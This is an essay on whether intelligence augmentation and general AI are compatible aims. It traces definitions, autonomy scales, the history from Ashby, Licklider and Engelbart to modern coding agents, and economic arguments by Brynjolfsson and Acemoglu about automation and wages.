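# Are Intelligence Augmentation and Highly Capable General AI Compatible Aims?

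## What the two aims are, and what would make them incompatible

Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the use of technology to improve a person's ability to understand and solve problems, with the person still taking part in the work. Writers usually contrast it with artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that do intellectual work themselves. The most ambitious form of AI research aims at general AI, a system that performs well across most intellectual tasks, including ones it was not specifically built for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general AI that matches people across those tasks, and superintelligence is general AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all of them. The AI research programme dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, and the classic case for augmentation appeared a few years later.

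A spreadsheet clearly counts as augmentation, and a chess program clearly counts as AI. A chatbot that drafts a contract while a lawyer rewrites every second clause is harder to classify. Some of the disagreement over whether one research effort can serve both aims comes from people classifying such systems differently, so both aims need careful definitions.

### What counts as augmentation

Later work builds on the definition given by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need, and derive solutions. This could mean understanding something faster or better, or understanding something that was previously too complex to grasp, and the same applied to finding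 solutions. He had in mind the working problems of diplomats, lawyers and scientists, and explicitly excluded "isolated clever tricks".

Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system made up of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods. Better notation or training therefore counts as augmentation, just as a better machine does. Parts of this system can run without the person. In his example of writing a memo, a person may plan the text in their head and leave the printing to a machine, while an "executive" process, which belongs to the person, decides which step comes next. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did, so that the person no longer takes part in it. By this definition, Engelbart's idea of augmentation already included automation. The machine automates the printing while augmenting the person's work on the memo as a whole.

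In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller (2025) distinguish human enhancements from mere tools. They define human enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal, or gives the person a capability that unenhanced people lack. A mere tool helps produce the right result without changing the person's functioning. For example, a calculator does the multiplication for its user without improving the user's mathematical ability. They use "intellectual augmentation" as a wider term that covers both. They suspect that, in the near term, AI systems that advise people on decisions will be tools rather than enhancements.

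David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, turned a similar idea into a test of what people can still do without a tool. His 2016 essay in *Nautilus* distinguishes two kinds of cognitive artifact, meaning objects that help people remember, search or calculate. With practice, users of a complementary artifact can eventually work from a mental copy of it, as expert abacus users do when they calculate in their heads. People who lose a competitive artifact, such as a calculator or satellite navigation, are no better at the task than when they started.

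John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, found the distinction useful but too simple, and made two objections in a 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first is that artifacts lie along a spectrum, and some fit neither category. Users can eventually do without Krakauer's abacus, as a cyclist does without training wheels. Danaher never outgrows his pen and notepad, but he thinks much better with them and does not feel that they compete with him. The second objection is that artifacts change which tasks the mind has to do. Someone with a to-do list no longer searches memory, but has to write the list, keep it somewhere and remember to look at it. Writing itself would fail Krakauer's test, and Socrates made a similar complaint about it in Plato's *Phaedrus*, yet hardly anyone regrets its invention. Danaher does not think this justifies every new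 device. People found something worthwhile to do after writing arrived, but that doesn't prove they will do so again.

*AI Extenders* (2019), by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold, makes the removal test look even weaker. It defines a cognitive extender as an external element, coupled to a person's thinking, whose whole benefit disappears when the element does. By this definition, every cognitive extender has the feature that Krakauer uses to identify a competitive artifact. The removal test measures dependence well but augmentation badly, because a mathematician who is helpless without paper is still a better mathematician with it. Engelbart's definition does not require the person to keep the gain after switching the machine off.

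The rest of this discussion relies mainly on a distinction between cognitive outsourcing and cognitive transformation. Outsourcing is handing a piece of thinking to a machine and taking back the answer. Transformation is gaining new concepts or operations from a machine that become part of one's own thinking. The terms come from Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017), who regard transformation as the deeper form of augmentation in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, though they grant that outsourcing matters too. Both terms describe what people do with a machine, and one program can serve either purpose, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold show with translation software. Someone who has the program translate a whole novel and simply takes the result has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the result and picks up elegant turns of phrase has learned from it. A translator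 who works through the text with the program, checking where it fails, can end up with a better translation than either would have produced alone.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is the range of tasks over which it performs well. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person directing or approving them. People often conflate the three when they describe AI as becoming "more advanced".

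In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate a system's performance against skilled adults, note whether it reaches that level in a narrow field or across most cognitive tasks, and grade its autonomy on a separate scale.

| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything |
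| 1 | Emerging: about equal to an unskilled person | Tool: the person controls the task and automates routine parts |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI has a substantive role when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: person and AI work as equals |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads and the person guides |
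| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous |

"Expert" appears in both columns but means different things. A chess engine that no human can beat is at the top of the performance column for its narrow field, yet Morris and colleagues give training with a chess-playing AI as an example of mere collaboration. They regard the two scales as correlated, because greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable. But designers and users can choose a lower level of autonomy. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will need a car that lets them do the driving.

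Other recent definitions of AGI also focus on what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores the breadth and depth of a system's skills from 0% to 100% against human cognition, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) extends the DeepMind levels with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. This focus matters for compatibility because if general AI had to be autonomous by definition, a general system that only ever advised people would be a contradiction in terms, and the dispute would be settled without examining any actual system.

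Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they hold the model, its tools and its environment fixed and vary only the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In one example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and reads the reports while the system suggests search terms and summaries. As an observer, the same user receives a finished report and has no control except an emergency off-switch. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, but it shows that the same capabilities can support very different divisions of labour.

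*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) fairly objects that the DeepMind autonomy levels describe how people choose to deploy a system and leave out its capacity for self-direction. The same objection applies to all such scales. Deployment and capacity can differ by a lot. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It seems best to count the capacity for long unsupervised work as a capability and to keep "autonomy" for how much of that capacity people let a system use. A developer who improves the capacity has then built a more capable system, even if every customer still approves every step.

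The word "agent" blurs the two again. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers still have no agreed definition. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on results. Tool AI gives answers, analysis or plans and leaves the choice and the action to people.

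### Four cases

The definitions disagree most about the calculator. It is far better than people at arithmetic but has no generality, and Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, "no AI". It does nothing until someone presses a key. Erler and Müller would call it augmentation without enhancement, Krakauer calls it competitive, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that its user has to internalise only how to use the buttons. Most of the disagreement disappears once the task is specified. The calculator automates the job of a clerk employed to multiply, while an engineer designing a bridge uses it to outsource one small step in thinking that remains the engineer's own.

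A photo editor such as Photoshop comes much closer to transformation. Carter and Nielsen point out that practised users have thoughts that were impossible before, such as applying the "clone stamp" (which copies one part of an image over another) to a particular layer. Without the program, users keep these concepts but can no longer apply them, so the removal test gives only a partial answer. Beginners get little from the program, so the effect also depends on practice. This is consistent with Engelbart, who listed training among the things that augment people.

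An aircraft autopilot has a modest, very narrow skill but can work autonomously, the reverse of a chess engine that trains a human player. In its basic form, it holds a heading and an altitude, and can do so for hours while the pilot touches nothing. Feng and colleagues make the general point that a system of limited ability can act autonomously when its task is simple and well defined. The autopilot automates holding a course and does not make anyone better at flying by hand. It may still help the pilot manage the flight as a whole by leaving more attention for weather, fuel and traffic.

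The hard case is a coding agent that reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again, with a programmer accepting or rejecting the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures exclude non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity.

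By the definition at the start of this section, that automates code-writing and augments software-making, provided the programmer plays a real part. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers lose interest and start to rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. When a programmer stops reading the changes, the work moves from augmentation towards automation, even if the agent hasn't changed. So a developer can aim at augmentation and make it easier, but cannot guarantee it by design alone.

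### Four ways the aims could conflict

The claim that the two aims are incompatible can mean at least four things, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

The conflict is technical if the two aims need different capabilities, so that work on one does little for the other. Hernández-Orallo and Vold give some reason to expect this, arguing that designing a system to work as an extension of a person is a different task from designing one to work alone, partly because an extension needs an accurate model of its user. But Morris and colleagues suggest that collaborators, AI-led experts and fully autonomous agents may all need to recognize when to ask a human for help and have some grasp of what people are thinking. If that is right, much of what makes a system a good partner to people also makes it a safer replacement for them.

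The two aims could compete for money and talent even if they rely on the same technology, since a researcher who spends a year on autonomous agents does not spend it on interfaces. Carter and Nielsen write that augmentation research has often competed with AI research for funding and talented people. They deny that the two conflict technically, though, and propose a merged field in which machine-learning models give people new operations to think with, as in their tool for designing fonts.

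A conflict of incentives arises when success at one aim weakens the motive for the other. An employer who can buy finished work has less reason to pay for software that makes employees better at producing it. The effect could also run the other way, if well-equipped workers became so productive that employers had little reason to replace them. Feng and colleagues suspect that researchers developing agents concentrate on automating tasks partly because the standard benchmarks reward a system for finishing a task alone. Augmentation has no equally simple score, and Carter and Nielsen admit that it is hard to say where to publish such work or how to judge it. Convenience can also weaken users' motive to build their own skills. For example, a driver with satellite navigation has little reason to learn the roads.

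Finally, the aims may be compatible for years and then become incompatible, because success at one ends the other. If a system becomes better than people at every part of a task, a person who takes part may contribute nothing or make the result worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. How bad this would be for augmentation depends on what augmentation is for. Engelbart judged it by the comprehension and solutions that people reach with the help of machines, and by that standard it would lose much of its practical point once machines reached better solutions unaided. Carter and Nielsen reply that learning to play chess or Go well is still worth doing although machines play better, and that changing how one thinks has value of its own. Their reply supports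 augmentation as a pursuit, but it gives less support to augmentation as a way of keeping people useful.

Someone can consistently accept one of these conflicts and deny another, as most participants in the debate do. An engineer may think that the strongest general model is also the best assistant, which rules out a technical conflict, and still expect the assistant to make its user redundant within a decade. A critic of the large laboratories may think that augmentation will always be worthwhile but is now losing the competition for funding. These conflicts need different remedies, which can work against each other. Doubling everyone's research budget would ease a conflict over resources, but by speeding up the development of the strongest systems, it might also make their users redundant sooner.

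## Augmentation and machine autonomy in the history of computing

The usual account of how the two aims diverged comes from John Markoff, who covered technology for the *New York Times* for 28 years. *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) places the split in the early 1960s, at two Pentagon-funded laboratories on either side of Stanford University. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", set up the Stanford AI Laboratory to build a thinking machine within a decade. Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), ran what became the Augmentation Research Center and wanted to extend people's abilities. Markoff said in a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, that two research communities grew out of these laboratories and "don't really speak to each other".

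McCarthy and Engelbart had different goals, but it is much less clear that their traditions developed separately. They shared a sponsor and borrowed each other's methods, and even the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which seems to refer to augmentation, first described something closer to an autonomous machine.

### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that social and economic problems had outgrown the people who had to solve them, and noted that IQ tests had found few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought waiting for another Archimedes was as misguided as a Roman engineer trying to get more power by breeding stronger slaves. Engineers after James Watt got that power from steam, and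 Ashby wanted an equivalent for the intellect.

His design depends on an idea of intelligence in which solving a problem means selecting an answer. Any random process will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking the right one. Ashby measured selection in bits, with a choice among N equally likely options counting as log₂ N bits. An obvious objection is that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. Ashby replied with the example of someone who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, so a small selection has set off a much larger one.

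A solving machine would take the secretary's place. The user names the conditions a society should meet, and Ashby's examples were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The designer connects the machine to the society, or to a model of it, and builds it so that it comes to rest only when those conditions hold. Until then, it keeps trying random changes. Ashby's homeostat worked this way on a small scale. It was built to keep four needles steady at their central positions, and when a bystander upset its settings, it tried random combinations from a stock of about 300,000 until the needles settled again.

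Ashby spent much of the paper on whether such a search would ever finish. With 1,000 components that can each take 100 values, the machine would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try. If it can settle each component separately, it has only 100,000 cases to try, which would take little more than a day at one per second. Ashby gave reasons to expect that real social and economic problems can often be divided this way, but admitted that the question needed more work.

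TIME's *Science* page compared the amplifier to a bulldozer engine, which amplifies its driver's muscle power. But a bulldozer driver steers all the time, while Ashby's user only picks the goal and the search then runs by itself. The user ends up with a better society but no better understanding of societies. This is cognitive outsourcing to a highly autonomous machine. The augmentation tradition took one of its best-known phrases from Ashby's paper, which appeared in *Automata Studies*, a volume that McCarthy, the founder of the rival tradition, edited with Claude Shannon.

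### Licklider and the interim

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to stay involved while a problem was still taking shape. The computers of his time could solve only problems that someone had fully formulated. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes a commander trying to direct a battle with such a machine. He formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for 47 seconds of computing. Long after the battle is over, he receives a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to simulate.

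Licklider also had some evidence about where a partnership would help. In the spring and summer of 1957, he kept a record of how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of what he considered thinking time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, he needed several hours to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had chosen what to work on largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

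Licklider's record of his own work is little evidence about technical work in general, and he hoped that he was not typical. But if a machine had done all his preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same working hours. Most of what the machine did would be automation, and that automation would greatly augment him.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that the programs don't cover. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations, draws graphs and does the clerical work between decisions. It also makes simple evaluations of proposed actions when there are enough statistics, and does some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in which it has "a clearly secondary status". Licklider did not expect this division to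 be permanent, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

He distinguished a partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do the rest. Both can look like a person and a machine sharing a task, but in a partnership the person does the work that people do well. In a semi-automatic system, the person does the work that nobody has yet managed to automate, and that share shrinks as the machine improves.

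Licklider conceded, to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He predicted that these years would be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. One of the founders of the augmentation tradition therefore thought the two aims were compatible for a time, but accepted that AI might end the partnership. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge later developed that prospect into forecasts of runaway machine intelligence. Licklider's range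 of 10 to 500 years was too wide to be a useful forecast, and the Air Force group's date of 1980 was far too early.

Licklider had money to spend on these ideas from 1962, when he became director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. According to Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, AI then received extraordinary support. Project MAC at MIT began with $14 million for 1963, in 2009 dollars, and was receiving more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s. The office also backed Engelbart's laboratory, whose committed sponsor was Robert Taylor, a later director of the office. Grudin, a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), finds it ironic that a psychologist who doubted the AI vision did so much to fund it. It seems less ironic given that Licklider thought a partnership required organizing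 a computer's memory, and expected much of the difficulty to lie in pattern recognition.

The strongest practical link between the traditions was time-sharing, in which many people use one large computer at once and it seems to respond to each of them immediately. Licklider listed it among the prerequisites for his partnership, because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes McCarthy as an early champion of time-sharing. AI researchers had their own reasons to want interactive computing, since they needed the biggest machines available and judged each other by programs that ran. Haigh concludes that early AI contributed more to computing through the infrastructure it built than by replicating human thought. Engelbart's group later built its system on time-shared computers.

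### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart looked to AI for methods as well as machines. In May 1962, he sent a research plan to Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 article "As We May Think" he had read years earlier. *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1962) mentions several projects on cooperation between people and computers, none of which he thought basic enough. He described work in AI and heuristic programming, which solves problems with rules of thumb, as "perhaps the most useful" guide for his early activities. His notes cite Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and McCarthy.

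Engelbart valued this work because AI researchers had developed explicit problem-solving methods for entirely artificial systems. An explicit description of the steps can help someone redesign how people solve problems, even if a machine followed those steps first. He also listed AI among the useful backgrounds for his staff of eight to ten. Because his plan sought support, he had some reason to mention a fashionable field, and he claimed only that AI would help at the beginning. Still, someone who regarded AI as the opposing camp is unlikely to have written this.

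His full report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), followed in October. In it, he argues that a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods form one system, so a small change in one part can spread through the rest. For example, a typewriter that could quickly copy passages from old drafts would make revision easier. People might then start writing before they had organized their thoughts, and more complicated ways of working might become practical.

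To see how much writing tools matter, Engelbart made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring for the hand. He wondered what kind of commerce, government or long written argument a civilization could have developed with only brick pencils. The demonstration clearly illustrated his hypothesis that the means by which people handle symbols influence which thoughts are practical for them to have, though it could not measure the effect of better tools.

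Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to problems, not to increase it. He later accepted the term because he saw the amplified intelligence as belonging to the whole system rather than to the person alone. He remarked that, by that standard, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries. AI could help his programme, but he argued that augmentation did not have to wait for more intelligent computers, since useful systems were possible with the machines of 1962.

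Engelbart's strategy was "bootstrapping", in which the researchers would build tools for their own work and use the resulting gains to build better ones. A separate group would adapt the tools for outsiders, starting with computer programmers. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart and his team demonstrated their oN-Line System (NLS) at a conference in San Francisco, showing the mouse, a five-finger keyset and on-screen editing. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) quotes Charles Irby, who later joined the laboratory, as remembering a spellbound audience. But in a 1969 dissertation, Engelbart's student David Evans described NLS as a highly developed "monologue support system" that did little to help people think together.

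### Why the laboratory closed

Engelbart hoped that a network would close this gap. In 1967, to the dismay of some of his staff, he volunteered his laboratory to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that the network's users would take up NLS. Bardini and Friedewald show from the laboratory's internal journal that most of those users wanted a library, and that simpler email programs soon made the NLS version unnecessary. ARPA gave little guidance on what the centre should do. By January 1972, a staff member was reporting that people elsewhere on the network regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

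Some of the engineers who had built NLS, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Those who stayed argued over whether they were doing research or running a service. In 1972, Engelbart put everyone into compulsory weekly discussion groups, where people complained about unclear goals and his habit of working out plans alone. Some then turned to Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help programme, and Engelbart offered to pay half the cost. Bardini and Friedewald rely heavily on a thinly fictionalized memoir for this last episode, so their account of the mood is less reliable than their account of the departures. ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, and SRI sold the project to Tymshare in 1977.

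In Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*, Engelbart instead blamed unfavourable reviews by other research groups, who said that microcomputers or AI could do the job better. He was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and the article dates the final loss of SRI's support to 1979, two years after the sale that Bardini and Friedewald describe. Both accounts can be true, because reviewers who already thought the laboratory was in trouble may have readily preferred the alternatives.

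Even in Engelbart's account, AI was only one of two rivals, and the other, PARC's work, was also a form of augmentation. PARC redesigned his ideas for ease of use, giving novices a mouse, a screen and an ordinary keyboard instead of a system that took training to master. The timing also counts against the idea that AI took his funding. According to Grudin, ARPA was sharply cutting its AI projects in the mid-1970s and ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975.

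### Competition for money

Grudin does find competition over a longer period. He argues that HCI, the study of how people use computers and how to make them easier to use, flourished when enthusiasm for AI fell. Around 1960, after AI's first disappointments, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for their large computers. They gave access to a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who built Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. In the long AI downturn after 1973, influential HCI groups formed at PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 in the late 1980s to below 2,000 in 1991, and in the 1990s computer science departments hired HCI staff and added the subject to their core courses.

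During AI booms, AI research had the advantage over human-computer interaction (HCI). By 1988, the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative was spending $400 million a year, in 2009 dollars. MCC, an industry research consortium where Grudin worked, turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise to make people ten times as productive. Researchers who expected intelligent machines within a few years also had little interest in better menus, since such machines would presumably solve any remaining interface problems.

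Three cycles are not much evidence for cause and effect, and other things changed at the same time. The Macintosh attracted computer scientists to HCI in the middle of an AI boom, largely because cheap machines had made good graphics practical. HCI is also an imperfect stand-in for augmentation, because much of it dealt with screen layouts and command names and lacked Engelbart's ambition. The most direct evidence of rivalry comes from the early 1990s, when AI was weak and the Pentagon had cut its support for the field. The National Science Foundation still moved much of the budget of its Human Interaction programme to AI topics, and AI researchers persuaded a programme manager there to give them a significant part of the money for collaboration systems.

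In 2009, Grudin thought the rivalry was fading because AI methods had begun to run on ordinary computers and HCI researchers were using them. By then, several people had worked in both fields, including Pattie Maes and Eric Horvitz, whose work in the late 1990s raised the more specific question of how much a program should do without being asked.

### Direct manipulation and software agents

In 1997, Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, debated this question with Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland at two conferences, and the magazine *interactions* published the exchange. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, see the effect immediately and can undo it. For example, someone looking for a film could move sliders for its length and year and watch the choices change. He wanted users to be able to predict what the computer would do and to feel responsible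 for the result, and he worried that software agents would make both harder.

Maes argued that tasks and online information were growing too fast for people to manage everything by hand. A software agent could learn someone's habits and interests, keep working while the person was away, and make suggestions or act on its own. But she rejected the idea that agents would replace direct manipulation, and accepted that users needed to understand and control their agents. Shneiderman was willing to have automation beneath an interface that users could predict. Both wanted more capable software, and their remaining disagreement was over how much it should do on its own initiative.

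*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, describes LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user, given the uncertainty about what the user wanted.

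As a simplified example of the rule, suppose that a correct action saves the user 10 seconds, an unwanted one wastes 30 seconds, and asking takes 2 seconds whatever the answer. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting saves 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) seconds on average, asking saves 10*p* − 2, and doing nothing saves zero. The program should do nothing when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and about 93%, and act without asking above that. Horvitz also wanted users to be able to start and stop the service easily, and wanted the program to do less when the user's goal was less certain, such as showing the relevant week without choosing an appointment.

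LookOut is a good example of AI used for augmentation, but a designer who follows its rule will give the program more autonomy as it improves. A better model can more often predict with near certainty what the user wants, so more cases cross the upper threshold. The threshold also falls as mistakes become easier to reverse. If an unwanted action takes 10 seconds to reverse instead of 30, the program should act without asking when there is an 80% probability that the user wants the action. The rule therefore serves the user's interests but doesn't guarantee that the user takes part.

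### From assistants to coding agents

SRI, where Engelbart had worked, led the next large attempt. From 2003, DARPA, formerly ARPA, paid SRI to run CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". Researchers from more than 20 organizations worked on an office assistant that would learn from its user, organize information and help prepare for meetings. SRI spun off the company Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone the following year. Siri carried out spoken requests, such as setting a reminder, and waited for the next one. It involved more of the delegation Maes described than a slider does, but it had little autonomy.

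Adam Cheyer, who worked on CALO, and Tom Gruber were two of Siri's founders. In the Robohub interview, Markoff names both, along with Horvitz, as AI researchers who see Engelbart as their hero, and estimates that half the AI field wants to keep people involved. This does not fit well with his remark that the two communities hardly speak. Some of the people who built the best-known AI assistants thought they were continuing Engelbart's work.

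The shift from aid to agent is clearest in programming. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest the next line or function as a programmer typed. The programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion and decided everything else. By 2023, programmers could also ask for explanations and changes in a chat window. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition presented Devin as an AI software engineer, with its own editor, command line and browser. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, OpenAI reused the name Codex for an agent, and GitHub enabled Copilot to take a written description of a problem, work on it in the background and return a finished change for review. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, described earlier, found that people made most of the planning decisions but only about a fifth of the execution decisions.

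Horvitz's rule helps to explain why this happened so quickly in programming. Models improved, and many mistakes do little harm because a programmer can test code automatically and restore the previous version if something breaks. Programmers can still have Copilot complete single lines, but companies have given them a wider choice of how much to delegate and a growing reason to delegate more.

Licklider's distinction between partnership and semi-automation applies well to the work left to programmers who use coding agents. Deciding what to build looks like the goal-setting he assigned to people. Reviewing an agent's changes is harder to classify, because some programmers review to understand and direct the software, while others do it only because companies cannot yet trust the agent's unchecked work. If the second reason is the main one, better agents will eliminate the need for review.

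Not every product moves in this direction. Markoff gives the example of Toyota, which had pushed towards fully automated assembly lines but later put skilled workers back into them. He explains that an automated line may be extremely reliable but does not improve by itself, while workers who know the process can suggest better ways to run it. In 2015, Toyota also announced research on a car that would watch over its driver like a guardian angel instead of driving alone. The company kept people involved because they still contributed something, as people did for a while when they teamed up with chess programs.

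These cases give little support to the idea that augmentation and AI need separate technologies. The best-documented relation between them is the exchange of methods, from Engelbart's reading of McCarthy to Horvitz's calculations. The two research communities also competed for money, but Engelbart's laboratory lost more to its own divisions and to other forms of augmentation than to AI. There are fewer cases of aids developing into autonomous agents, and these cases are mostly recent and mostly in software, but this development is the most likely to make the two aims incompatible.

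## The view that the two aims compete

Some economists argue that the two aims already compete, before any machine can make its user redundant. They say researchers who try to copy human abilities mostly produce substitutes for workers, while tools that would let people do new things get too little money and attention. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, made the best-known version of this argument.

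### The Turing Trap

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by asking whether it could imitate a person so well that a questioner could not tell the difference. Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that thousands of researchers and engineers have pursued this goal ever since, whether or not they say so. He calls the goal "human-like" rather than "human-level" AI because intelligence has many dimensions, and a 1970s pocket calculator could already multiply better than any person.

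Imitating what people do is a convenient target for AI. A professor looking for graduate projects can pick a task people already do, knowing that it is possible and useful. A manager can use a machine for one step of an existing process and measure the saving without redesigning the business. Tax law also encourages imitation. When Brynjolfsson wrote, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company that made a billion dollars with no employees would also pay no payroll taxes.

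The next premise is that imitating humans limits the value AI can create. Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in Greece, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and treating the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, but their medicine would still have relied on bloodletting. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from goods that did not exist in the ancient world. On a smaller scale, robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, while Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

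This premise is weaker against general AI than against ordinary automation. Daedalus's machines do only the jobs that existed when he built them. A machine that matched people at everything could also invent medicines and jet engines, so the ceiling would disappear. The thought experiment is still a good argument against copying existing jobs one at a time, which is how many companies automate.

The premise about bargaining power is stronger. People a company needs can insist on a share of what it earns. Much of their power comes from the knowledge in their heads, which nobody else can own. Once a company has put that knowledge into software, it can own and copy the knowledge and no longer needs the person. Wealth then becomes more concentrated, and political power tends to follow, so the people who lost out also lose the means of changing the rules. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap.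 A government could redistribute the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners mostly did not.

Brynjolfsson supports his claims about tax and wages with data, but his account of researchers' motives is based more on impressions. He also relies on his own 2018 study, which found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task. That result made full automation look hard, but it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. He wants to remove the excess incentives for automation without slowing technology down, and he expects augmentation to do well once those incentives are gone.

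### Tasks, output and wages

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has made similar arguments for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that he was pleased by Brynjolfsson's growing support for AI that complements people, which Acemoglu called "my bugbear for almost two decades". He and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that makes the claim about wages more precise.

In the model, production consists of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. If people do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks, and labour's share of income equals its share of the tasks, then output of $100 per worker gives an average wage of $60. If machines then take over 10 of those 60 tasks, labour's share falls to 50%, and output per worker has to rise by 20%, to $120, to keep the wage at $60. If automation raises output by only 10%, the wage falls to $55, even though the economy is richer.

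New tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect. Suppose output has reached $120 and new products then add 25 such tasks. People now do 75 tasks out of 125, which restores their old share of 60%, and the wage rises to $72 even if the new tasks add nothing to output. But if machines do the 25 new tasks, labour's share falls to 50 out of 125, or 40%. This possibility is the main reason general AI worries these economists more than earlier machines did. A power loom could not do the clerical jobs that appeared after it, whereas a sufficiently general system might do each new job as soon as it appeared.

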